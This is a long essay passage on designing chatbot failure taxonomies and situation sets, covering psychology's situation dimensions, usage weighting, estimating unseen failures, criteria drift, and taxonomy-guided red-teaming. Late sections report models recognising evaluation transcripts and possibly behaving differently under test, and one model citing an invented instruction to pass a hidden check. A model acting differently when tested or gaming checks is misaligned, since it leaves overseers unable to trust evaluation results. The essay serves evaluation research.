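Two invented conversations show that this is not quite enough. A tourist asks how high the deck of the Sydney Harbour Bridge is above the water. Another user asks the same question in the same words, after telling the chatbot that they have lost their job and can't see a reason to go on. Both messages are direct fact questions. The chatbot should give the tourist the number, but it should withhold it from the second user and respond to the danger that they may be in.

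Suppose the chatbot gives both users the number. Its failure is that it treated them alike, but the rule above would allow an evaluator to leave them in one category, because the difference between them didn't change its behaviour. The rule therefore has to cover differences that *should* change the system's behaviour as well as those that do, and somebody has to decide which ones should before looking at the results.

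Averaging makes the problem worse. If one fact question in 500 comes from someone in the second user's position, a chatbot that fails all of those questions and answers the rest correctly will still score 99.8% in the category.

An evaluator could try to fix this by splitting the category, for instance by recording whether the user has shown signs of distress. Shelby and colleagues allow for such extra layers, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Adding five yes-or-no features to 57 request types gives 57 × 2⁵ = 1,824 combinations, and adding ten gives more than 58,000. Most would contain few or no real conversations, and an evaluator could not test them all properly.

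Two things limit the number. The first is that a chatbot can respond only to what it has access to. If the second user had never mentioned losing their job, the two transcripts would be identical and no chatbot could be expected to tell them apart. So the only relevant details are those in the conversation and in any earlier conversations the system can draw on. That is still a lot of text, but far less than everything Garfinkel's students were trying to write down.

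An evaluator can also check which features matter by changing one at a time. For example, the evaluator could add spelling mistakes to copies of 200 factual questions and compare the failure rates with those for the originals. If the rates are about the same, spelling probably doesn't need its own category. When a change alters what the correct response is, as adding signs of distress does, the evaluator checks whether the chatbot's response changes to match. I think this answers most of Suchman's objection for practical purposes, though an evaluator can still test only the features that somebody has thought of.

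### How psychologists classify situations

Psychologists have a similar problem, because people also behave differently in different situations. According to *Situation Change*, psychologists distinguish three kinds of information about a situation. Cues are things an observer can record, such as who is present, where they are and what they are doing. Characteristics are the meanings people attach to those cues, such as whether a situation is threatening or enjoyable. Classes are kinds of situation, such as job interviews.

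The two bridge conversations have the same final message but very different characteristics. Some research on people suggests that evaluators should focus on the characteristics. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* cites an earlier finding that situations with similar characteristics lead to similar behaviour even when their cues differ. If the same were true of chatbots, a fairly short list of characteristics could replace an endless list of cues. But chatbots can be sensitive to small changes in wording that a person would ignore, so this needs testing before anyone relies on it.

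The most widely used list of characteristics is DIAMONDS, which Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues introduced in *The Situational Eight DIAMONDS* (2014). The name combines the first letters of its eight dimensions, except for the O, which is the second letter of "positivity".

| Dimension | A situation scores high if it involves |
|---|---|
| Duty | Work, obligations or decisions with consequences |
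| Intellect | Learning, reasoning or deep thought |
| Adversity | Threats, conflict, criticism or blame |
| Mating | Romantic or sexual opportunities |
| pOsitivity | Pleasure, enjoyment or reward |
| Negativity | Stress, frustration or sadness |
| Deception | Dishonesty, mistrust or hidden intentions |
| Sociality | Communication and forming relationships |

*Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies* explains that the researchers derived these dimensions from the Riverside Situational Q-sort, a questionnaire with 89 items about everyday situations. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. They found eight groups and made each one a dimension.

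DIAMONDS scores every situation on eight dimensions instead of sorting situations into categories. It needs no catch-all category, because any situation can be scored, but the scores may still miss what matters. Factor analysis can find only dimensions that the questionnaire asks about, and the questionnaire was about people's everyday lives. None of the eight dimensions covers whether the person can check what they are told, which is the most important feature of the conversation about the year the bridge opened.

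Characteristics also depend on who is judging them. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* gives the example of a conference room that one person finds stressful and another finds energising. An annotator has to guess from the transcript how the user saw the situation, and the transcript may contain very little evidence of this.

#### From dimensions to classes

Bhatia, Yang and Cohen (2026), in *The Structure of Social Situations*, tried to connect broad dimensions like these to specific kinds of situation. They collected more than 20,000 descriptions of interactions between two people from participants' stories, published fiction, blogs and autobiographical accounts. Language models coded each description on a very large set of features, including the two people's relationship, activity, location and goals. The researchers used the results to build a detailed taxonomy of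 situations, then related its classes to characteristics from earlier theories, such as conflict, power and duty.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Uses AI to Examine Social Exchanges and Interactions* reports that the taxonomy contains dozens of classes. The study also reproduced, on a much larger scale, earlier findings about which characteristics occur together and which cues they go with. This is decent evidence that a finite list can describe the structure of everyday situations, at least roughly.

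The study is weaker evidence about how complete the list is. The researchers acknowledge that short stories probably leave out more complicated situations, that all the texts were in English, and that language models have their own biases. People also write stories about events that seem worth telling. The material includes mishaps with pets, but people are unlikely to write a story about asking a colleague to fix a spreadsheet formula. Requests like that make up much of what people ask chatbots, so an evaluator would have to check these classes against real chatbot conversations before using them.

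#### Using the dimensions with a language model

Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, offer some direct evidence that characteristics of situations matter for language models. They trained a small network to place each prompt on five scales, such as "rigorous" to "brainstorming" and "formal" to "playful", and used the prompt's position to set the temperature of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Raising the temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, so its text is more varied and less predictable.

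On open-ended instructions, this method had a win rate of 30%, compared with 26% for the best fixed temperature. In simulated social interactions, it scored slightly higher on achieving the characters' goals (0.80 compared with 0.78), but the difference was not statistically significant. On school mathematics problems, it did worse than always choosing the most likely word. The situation seems to carry some useful information about how a model should respond, though not for every kind of task.

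Kong and Lin match their five scales to five of the DIAMONDS dimensions, but the match is loose. For example, the scale from "formal" to "playful" may not measure sociality, since a formal dinner is also a social occasion.

In one preliminary experiment, the researchers ran 245 simulated interactions at four fixed temperatures. Moving between the middle settings reversed 16–17% of the individual outcomes, from a goal achieved to a goal missed or the other way round. Some of these outcomes would probably have changed even if the researchers had rerun the interaction at the same temperature. A single test in each of two situations is therefore weak evidence of which one the model handles better, however carefully the situations are defined.

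### Checking a set for uneven coverage

Dimensions are perhaps most useful for checking an existing list of situations. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HEART-Bench* for a test of whether language models can predict what a fictional character would do. They created 11 characters with different personalities, gave each 1,000 invented memories, and put them in the same 64 situations. In one, a schoolchild is about to present a group project when a teammate arrives without the model they built and begs the child to lie about what happened to it.

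Experts used DIAMONDS as a guide to draft eight situations for each of eight stages of life, and a language model expanded the drafts. Two psychology researchers then rated every situation from 1 (not present) to 7 (strongly present) on all eight dimensions. When their ratings differed by more than a point, they reassessed the situation together.

Scores were uneven on three of the eight dimensions. On negativity, 62 of the 64 situations scored 5 or higher, and 39 got the maximum of 7. On positivity, only four scored 5 or higher, and none got a 7. On mating, 48 got the minimum of 1, and only seven scored 5 or higher. The other five dimensions were much better balanced, with between 21 and 36 situations scoring 5 or higher on each.

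Peng and colleagues say the imbalance was intentional because many of their situations centre on conflict or adversity. That is reasonable for a test of character, since people's personalities may show more clearly under pressure. But a reader who knew only that the 64 situations "span" all eight dimensions might assume the scores apply to pleasant situations too, and there is hardly any evidence for that. The ratings took two people a modest amount of work, and I think more designers of situation sets should publish similar ones.

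The check tests each dimension separately, though, so it can't detect missing combinations. A set could include many situations with high duty and many with high deception, but none with both, such as one where an employee discovers that their manager is falsifying accounts. If each dimension is either high or low, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, so 64 situations can cover at most a quarter of them. Some combinations will be rare or nonsensical, but an evaluator would want to know which plausible ones are missing.

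A set can also cover situations evenly without reflecting how often they occur. A set with equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant situations would pass this check even if users brought a chatbot nine unpleasant situations for every pleasant one.

### Weighting situations by use

How often each situation occurs can make a large difference to the overall result. Suppose an evaluator tests a chatbot in three situations and finds the failure rates in this table:

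| Situation | Failure rate | Share of use | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 5% | 70% | 3.5 points |
| Help with writing | 10% | 25% | 2.5 points |
| Legal questions | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |

The plain average of the three failure rates is 15%, but most people ask factual questions, which the chatbot handles well. Weighting each rate by its share of use gives 7.5%.

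Weighting can also reverse a comparison between chatbots. A rival chatbot that fails 8% of the time in all three situations would be much better by the plain average, at 8% compared with 15%, but slightly worse for the actual mix of users, at 8% compared with 7.5%. The plain average measures how a chatbot does in a typical category on the list, while a company deciding which chatbot to release usually wants to know how it will do in a typical conversation.

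This calculation assumes that the three situations cover everything. Suppose instead that they cover 90% of use, in the same proportions as before, and that nobody has tested the other tenth. If *f* is the failure rate in the untested conversations, the overall rate is:

0.9 × 7.5% + 0.1 × *f*

The overall failure rate is 6.75% if the chatbot never fails in those conversations and 16.75% if it always does. Both extremes are unlikely, but the test results can't rule out anything in between. It is also now unclear which chatbot fails less often, because the rival's overall rate could be anywhere from 7.2% to 17.2%.

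The range is exactly as wide as the untested share. A catch-all category is valuable because it measures that share. Wan and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.5% of their test conversations fell into "other", and with an untested share that small, the range here would run only from about 7.5% to 8%. But if the instructions discourage using a catch-all, as Potts and Sudhof's did, annotators put odd conversations into categories where they don't belong. The failure rates for those categories then no longer apply to everything in them, and the uncertainty remains but is harder to see.

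The shares used as weights have to come from the product under test, or one with similar users, and they have to use the same unit as the failure rates. Chatterji and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT, for instance, are shares of messages, so it would be wrong to multiply them by failure rates per conversation.

Weights also can't correct for unusual tests within a category, such as the deliberately difficult mental-health conversations that OpenAI used.

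Finally, weighting situations by their share of use counts every failure as equally bad. In the example, legal questions make up 5% of use and 20% of failures, and a mistake about a tenancy agreement may do far more harm than a clumsy sentence in an email. An evaluator who publishes only the weighted total of 7.5% hides the chatbot's worst result. It is better to report the failure rate for each situation as well, so that readers who care about legal advice can find the rate for legal questions.

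### Estimating what the list has missed

The untested share in the last example was an assumption. Two statistical methods can estimate how much is missing from a list, and both are simple enough to do by hand.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose an evaluator collects 200 failures, sorts them into types without a fixed list, and finds that 12 types have a single example each. Then:

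share of failures belonging to unseen types ≈ types seen once / failures observed = 12 / 200 = 6%

This works because the next failure to arrive is in much the same position as one removed at random from the collection. The removed failure would be of a type not found among the other 199 only if it were the sole example of its type, which is true of 12 of the 200 failures, or 6%. The chance that the next failure will be a new type should therefore also be about 6%.

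The estimate describes the share of future failures that will belong to types not yet seen. It doesn't give the number of missing types, which could be 60 that each make up 0.1% of failures, or 600 that each make up 0.01%. A single type is very unlikely to make up the whole 6%, since a type that common would almost certainly have appeared in 200 failures.

The method assumes that the 200 failures are independent random draws from the same population as the next one. If they all came from one user, or from a search for a particular problem, the 6% applies only to more failures of that kind. The estimate also depends heavily on how finely the evaluator divides types. An evaluator who separates "wrong date" from "wrong year" will have more types with only one example, and so a higher estimate, than one who merges them. The formula is also no use for labels chosen from a fixed list, because annotators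 can't report a new type.

#### What zero new categories means

The second method is for evaluators who have looked for new categories and found none. When Shelby and colleagues tried their taxonomy on 294 randomly chosen dialogues, no new mode or strategy emerged. The true share of dialogues with something new could still be above zero. If that share is *p*, the chance of finding none in 294 independent dialogues is (1 − *p*)²⁹⁴, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%.

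So the result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as one dialogue in a hundred containing a mode or strategy that is missing from the taxonomy. That rate might be acceptable for a small product, but in a million conversations it would mean up to 10,000 such cases. A shortcut for this calculation is to divide three by the number of items examined, and 3 / 294 is about 1%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and most of the ways they could fail would make the limit too low:

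- **The dialogues are a random sample of the conversations that matter.** Here they were a random sample of two public collections only.
- **The annotator recognises a new category when one appears.** If the annotator would notice only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2%, which matters here because the annotator had helped write the taxonomy.
- **The items are independent.** The 294 dialogues contained 1,247 user turns, and dividing three by 1,247 would give a more impressive limit of 0.24%. But turns in the same dialogue aren't independent.
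- **Future conversations resemble past ones.** The limit doesn't cover new kinds of request that appear after the sample was taken.

The shortcut also helps evaluators decide how much to read. To rule out any new situation that occurs in more than 0.1% of conversations, they need to read about 3,000 conversations without finding one. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages. At that rate, an evaluator would need to read roughly 30,000 randomly chosen messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. Evaluators are more likely to find rare and dangerous situations by asking doctors, lawyers or moderators what goes wrong in their work than by reading more conversations. Shelby and colleagues similarly found several rare kinds of request by reading earlier theory.

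### How benchmark designers choose their tests

These calculations all start from a random sample, or at least one whose relation to real use is known. Few standard tests for language models have such a sample. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring method, from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The review covers reasoning, programming and many other abilities as well as conversation, so it describes general habits in the field more than the quality of situation sets.

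The researchers began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read the rest. The table shows some of their findings. The sampling percentages overlap because many designers combined methods.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Chose items only because they were readily available | 12.3% |
| Chose items partly because they were readily available | a further 27.0% |
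| Selected items deliberately to cover a defined range of tasks, at least in part | 55.2% |
| Sampled at random from a defined range of tasks, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Sampled only at random | 7.0% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The experts didn't always agree. When two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a version of kappa, so small differences between these percentages don't mean much. The overall pattern is still clear enough, with almost two-fifths of the benchmarks relying at least partly on readily available material and fewer than a fifth using any random sampling.

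Using available material can distort results in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, although the definition of the test doesn't mention this, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. Conversations in a public collection may also share unstated features, and a random sample from the collection will have them too.

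Deliberate selection is not necessarily worse than random sampling, and for rare situations it is often the only practical choice. HEART-Bench is a good example of doing it openly. But the average over hand-picked items is not a sound estimate of how a model does in general. One solution, which Bean and colleagues also recommend, is stratified sampling, in which the evaluator divides conversations into situations and draws at random within each one. Rare situations can then get as many tests as common ones, and the evaluator can weight the results by each situation's share of usage to calculate an overall rate.

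The 53.4% figure for evidence of validity is less reassuring than it sounds because the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as a designer's own suggestion that the benchmark captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

The lack of statistical tests matters most when evaluators split their results by situation, because every split leaves fewer conversations in each group. Suppose the 30% failure rate for legal questions came from six failures in 20 tests. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12% to 54%. Legal questions are only 5% of use, so the overall failure rate would vary by at most about two percentage points across that range. But people with legal questions could be using a chatbot that is usually right or one that is wrong more than half the time.

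HEART-Bench has 673 questions, but they come from only 64 situations, with up to 11 characters in each. If a model misreads a situation, it may get the questions about several characters wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole situations instead of individual questions. This usually gives wider intervals, but it is the right approach for drawing conclusions about situations that were not in the test.

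## What happens to the categories when models and users change?

A random sample reflects the conversations people were having when the evaluator drew it. Companies keep replacing their models, and people keep finding new uses for them, so categories that fit last year's conversations may fit this year's badly.

Suppose a company counts 40 cases of "wrong information" per 1,000 conversations in January and 20 in June. At least four kinds of change could lie behind the drop:

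- **Known failures become more or less common.** The assistant may make fewer mistakes, or users may ask fewer factual questions.
- **New failures appear.** The assistant may now get the facts right but cite web pages that don't support them, and the list may have no category for that.
- **Evaluators revise what they count as a failure.** They may have decided that a date one year out is close enough.
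- **Developers train against the list.** The assistant may have learned the answers to the test questions, so that it gets the Sydney Harbour Bridge right and other bridges wrong.

The easiest change to handle is a known failure becoming more or less common, because the categories still work. Self-contradiction went from almost absent to common when chatbots began using neural networks, and the most frequent patterns that Potts and Sudhof found in older conversations also appeared in newer models' replies. The main precaution is to keep categories for failures that have become rare.

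Changes in use are harder to spot from failure counts. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The share of interactions in which people delegated a task to it rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. A shift like this can change the overall failure rate even if the agent stays the same, so evaluators also need to count situations.

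### Failures that are not on the list

In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) tested whether a program could find types of failure missing from a list. They took three collections of dialogues, each with nine known types of error, and hid some of the types while training a detector. The detector then had to group the dialogues with errors of the hidden types and define each group.

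Their detector, SEEED, works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises the dialogue, concentrating on signs that something is wrong with the last reply. It doesn't receive the error definitions, because a detector trained on summaries that echoed them might learn to recognise only the known types.
2. Two small neural networks turn the dialogue and its summary into embeddings, which the program combines.
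3. During training, the program moves dialogues with the same known error closer together and pushes dialogues with different errors apart. It gives extra attention to examples that are easy to confuse.
4. A clustering algorithm groups the dialogues. The clustering is "soft", meaning that a dialogue can belong partly to several groups. If its best match is not a known type, a language model writes a name and definition for the new group.

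A program that has learned to separate familiar errors may also separate unfamiliar ones. The table shows the share of hidden errors that each method identified correctly when the researchers hid four of the nine error types.

| Collection | Random guessing | GPT-4o | SEEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDI-Error (artificial dialogues about tasks and documents) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| ABCEval (people talking to chatbots) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
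| Soda-Eval (artificial open-ended dialogues) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

SEEED did better than GPT-4o on all three collections, even though GPT-4o's instructions defined the hidden types and left out only the examples. GPT-4o could therefore recognise errors from a description, while SEEED had to discover them. But SEEED's lead nearly disappeared on two of the collections when the researchers hid six types (0.50 against 0.49 on ABCEval, and 0.32 against 0.31 on Soda-Eval).

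The scores are also low in absolute terms. On FEDI-Error, SEEED got almost four in five hidden errors wrong. Its best result was on ABCEval, where the test portion has only 44 faulty replies and an existing clustering method scored slightly higher (0.64).

Real conversations would be harder still, because every dialogue in the experiment ended with a faulty reply and the researchers told the clustering algorithm how many error types there were. In the bridge conversation, the difficult part is noticing that 1936 is wrong, and the experiment doesn't test that.

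The definitions were more successful, though the language model wrote them from dialogues that the detector had already matched to the right type. For a hidden type called "ignore", the model produced "off-topic response", which means much the same. For "antisocial", which covered unsafe or inappropriate behaviour, it produced "disrespectful" and described only offensive and aggressive language. An evaluator who adopted that definition would miss polite but dangerous advice.

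GPT-4o dates from 2024 and SEEED's small networks use an even older design, so current models may do much better. Mittal and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to help list the ways agents fail users who delegate tasks to them, but people made the final decisions. The researchers read Reddit posts until they had 120 that described such failures, then drew up an initial list. The model searched larger and larger samples for failures the list didn't cover, and the first author reviewed each proposal. Six proposals became new categories, for a total of 23, and the researchers stopped when a round added nothing.

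Some of the 23 failure types would hardly have made sense for a chatbot ten years ago, such as an agent that uses up time and computing power without making progress. The search covered fewer failures than its size suggests. One sample contained 16,350 posts, but the researchers' classifier later found failures in only 2.7% of all posts, which would be about 440 in a sample of that size. Reddit posts also leave out failures that nobody noticed. In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, the failures that 73 experienced users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. A list based on complaints is therefore likely to be least complete for the most severe failures.

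Letting a model propose categories can also produce far too many. The instructions in *RankJudge* tell the model to propose a change only when repeated evidence supports it, so that a single odd conversation doesn't get its own category.

A new failure could also fall into a broad existing category instead of the catch-all, and months could pass before anyone saw a reason to change the list. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared eight fixed categories with groups that a program derived from descriptions of agents' failures. The fixed category "incomplete" contained 264 of the 961 failures, which the program had spread across 163 groups. But the groups had fewer than two of these failures each on average, so most would be too small to track over time. Reading a sample from each large category every few months would be a reasonable compromise.

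### Standards that change during grading

Evaluators can also change their minds about what counts as a failure, sometimes within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine software practitioners build an automatic evaluation. The practitioners had a language model extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They then graded some of its outputs as good or bad and chose written criteria for a program to apply to the rest.

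Five of the nine participants added or wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities. Some participants changed earlier grades. One gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent, despite not believing it was bad.

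People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant in their study said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before looking at outputs.

The study was small, and the participants were mostly new to the task, so some of the drift may come from people learning it. Someone who has graded customer-service conversations for years would probably change their criteria less. Still, the result fits how researchers build failure taxonomies by hand, revising definitions as they read.

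Drift can improve a definition or lower the standard, and the proper-noun example could be a case of either. Suppose 30 of 100 outputs contain at least one entity that isn't a proper noun, but most of the entities are wrong in only five. Changing the rule from "all entities must be proper nouns" to "most entities must be proper nouns" cuts the failure rate from 30% to 5% without any change in the model. This may be right if the stricter rule was unreasonable. But if evaluators relax each rule that a model keeps breaking, the failure rate will fall even if the model doesn't improve.

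Language models also drift when they revise criteria. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied checklists for grading reports on the security of invented computer systems. A report passed only if it met every item. With hand-written checklists, 96–98% of correct reports passed. With checklists written by a model, 2–8% did, mainly because the model had added requirements that weren't part of the task. Changing the grading model made a difference of only a few percentage points.

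The researchers then asked models to review and improve the checklists without seeing any human labels. The models added requirements to a hand-written checklist, such as advice on fixing the problems, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another checklist, which a model had already corrected using human labels, the models deleted a "vague" item on whether the report had left out any real weakness. That checklist had caught every report with an omission its author hadn't anticipated, but after the revision it caught 8–25% of them.

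Clearer wording of the criteria doesn't necessarily help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when models clarified criteria without human labels, AI judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. Measured only by inter-annotator agreement, this would look like an improvement.

The best protection against drift that Asgari and colleagues found was to treat each revision like a change to software. They tested each new version against human-labelled examples, checked which items caught real faults, and did not let the model change items that came from human labels. Nine of ten checklists that would otherwise have drifted stayed within five percentage points of their original quality. For a failure taxonomy, this would mean keeping some human-labelled conversations and rejecting any new definition that misclassifies more of them, unless people decide that the old labels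 were mistaken.

### Training against the list

Once a list of categories is public, developers can use it to improve their models. The list is useful if it helps them make a chatbot more accurate in general, but it's a problem if the chatbot improves only on the categories or examples in the test.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from tests of whether models follow precise instructions. IFEval, a widely used one, has 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times. By 2025 many models scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 other kinds of instruction. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

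Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting. They think models had learned the 25 published kinds of instruction and not the general skill. Overfitting is probably part of the cause, but they also chose challenging new instructions, so a model that had never seen either test might still do worse on IFBench.

Their training experiments avoid this difficulty. Training a model on more of the published kinds of instruction changed its score less on the new test than on the published one. Even changing the numbers in an instruction mattered. Models trained on one range and tested on another, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test, did consistently worse than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range worked at least as well as training on the exact range, which suggests that more varied training is a fairly good remedy.

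Training for the list can also make a model worse at things that aren't on it. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the 25 published kinds and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (published kinds) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (kinds not used in training) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

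The improvement carried over to unfamiliar instructions, but general chat got worse. Pyatkin and colleagues note that models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the task. For example, a model asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word may follow the rule but produce a poor recipe.

Models' rankings seem to change less than their scores when a test gets harder. *ComplexIF* (2026) gave seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) a harder test than IFBench, with several turns and constraints. Each model's score was 46–67% of its IFBench score, but the order of the models was similar, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. A published test may therefore still help someone choose between models, though its failure rate is a poor estimate of how often a model will fail elsewhere.

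Test questions also leak into the text that models learn from, so a model can be trained on a test without its developer intending it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that this worsened sharply in autumn 2026. In one example, Kimi K3.1 Pro justified its choice of formula by citing an instruction that appeared nowhere in the task, and submitted an answer that the hidden test accepted. This suggests a leak but doesn't prove one, because the model could have made up the instruction and been lucky.

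Most of this evidence concerns instructions and tasks with checkable answers, so it applies only indirectly to categories such as "ignored the question". An evaluator can look for the same problem by writing new examples for each category and keeping them private. If a chatbot does much better on the published examples than on private ones of similar difficulty, the published failure rate is too low.

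### Models that recognise tests

Fresh examples don't help if a model behaves differently because it can tell that they are tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their company's older ones.

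This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not that they check for tests unprompted or behave differently when they detect one. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may differ from the private conversations that companies handle.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments that altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. Their safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In other experiments, researchers inserted or removed models' written remarks about being tested, which had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports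 that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because it seemed to recognise the test.

The risk is greatest for situation sets, because evaluators use them to write test conversations. Evaluators can apply a failure taxonomy to logs of real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Comparing failure rates in test and real conversations is a useful check. If a chatbot gives wrong information in 2% of test conversations and 8% of similar real ones, it may be recognising the tests, or the tests may be too easy. In either case, the 2% figure understates how often the chatbot gives wrong information in real use.

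### Revising the list without losing the comparison

As models and users change, an evaluator who never revises the categories will gradually end up counting the wrong things. Revising them every month keeps them relevant, but then the evaluator can't tell whether the system is improving, because each month's figures depend on different definitions.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, measured how much revising a test can change its results. A new release of τ²-bench, which has AI agents handle customer-service requests, changed the grading criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved conversations without running any agent again. The result flipped for 77 of them, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

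#### Versioning

The simplest precaution is versioning, which means giving each edition of the list a number, not altering it afterwards, and stating which edition produced each figure. Each edition should include the definitions, the instructions to annotators, and the name of any annotating model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system called RULERS that does part of this by packaging criteria into numbered bundles that can't be edited. With versioning, readers can see that two figures aren't comparable, but not how different the figures would have been under the same definitions.

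#### Relabelling a fixed sample

To measure that difference, evaluators can keep a fixed sample of old conversations and label it again with each new edition. Suppose they widen "wrong information" in June to include claims that the assistant can't support:

| Sample | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations from January | 10% | 13% |
| 1,000 conversations from June | not labelled | 14% |

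The published rate goes from 10% to 14%, but three of those four percentage points come from the new definition. The remaining point could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. Labelling some of the June conversations with the old definition too would show whether the trend is the same under both definitions.

Relabelling can also introduce errors. When Liu regraded saved telecom conversations with newer τ²-bench code, the program misread four files without giving an error message, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. Liu recommends publishing a list of every result that changed, so that people can read some of those conversations and decide whether the new labels make sense.

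A fixed sample can also reveal a change in the annotator, which matters when the annotator is a language model that its developer may update without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had an AI judge repeatedly score a set of human-labelled items while it monitored new ones. Because the items in the set never change, any change in how they are scored must come from the judge. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs in which Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, and in 110 of 120 runs in which Li gave the judge stricter instructions.

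Checking often for a change can also cause false alarms. Li found that the common method of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and those chances add up. Li's method uses a test designed for continuous monitoring, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

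The fixed sample needs extra examples of rare failures, and it will eventually go out of date. Evaluators can't use a sample collected before people delegated long tasks to models to test whether a new definition works on those tasks, so they need to add recent conversations from time to time and report results for the old and new parts separately.

#### Fixed top levels

A list with levels lets evaluators keep the broad categories fixed and revise the specific ones below them. Higashinaka and colleagues did something similar with their four scopes in 2021. Broad categories also need less data to establish, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* showed for debates between models.

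Broad totals stay comparable only if a revision keeps every failure in the same broad category. If evaluators split "ignore question" into "question not answered" and "question partly answered", both new labels must stay under the response scope. Evaluators should also count the conversations with at least one response error instead of adding up labels that may overlap.

A total that stays the same can hide important changes. Suppose that in one month the number of conversations with ignored questions falls from 40 to 20, while the number with ignored requests rises from 20 to 40. If no conversation has both faults, the number with a response error stays at 60, and a developer who sees only that total will miss both changes.

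## How have failure taxonomies been used to direct red-teaming?

Evaluators can use a failure taxonomy to choose test conversations as well as to label them afterwards. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail, and without a plan they tend to repeat attacks that are familiar or have already worked. With a list of failures, an evaluator can take each one, such as dangerous medical advice, and identify situations in which it might happen.

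### Crossing harms with situations

Structured red-teaming has five steps:

1. Choose the categories of harm to test.
2. Cross them with attributes of the situation, such as the type of user, the topic and the length of the conversation. Each combination is a cell in a grid.
3. Fill each cell with test conversations.
4. Score every conversation against written criteria.
5. Report the failure rate for each cell, or for groups of cells if single cells hold too few tests.

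A tester might target one combination of situation and failure type, such as dangerous medical advice to a teenager in a conversation of more than 20 turns. The test may produce a different failure. For example, the chatbot may refuse to give the advice but insult the teenager for asking. Annotators should therefore record every failure they find, not just the one the tester was trying to cause.

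Even a grid of ten harms, five user types and four conversation lengths has 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 cells, so 1,000 tests allow only five per cell. As the table shows, seeing no failures in five tests is weak evidence that the true failure rate is low. The last column gives the highest true failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at the 95% confidence level, assuming the tests are independent and representative of the cell.

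| Level of reporting | Tests | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 5 | 45% |
| One harm for one user type | 20 | 14% |
| One harm | 100 | 3% |
| One conversation length | 250 | 1.2% |

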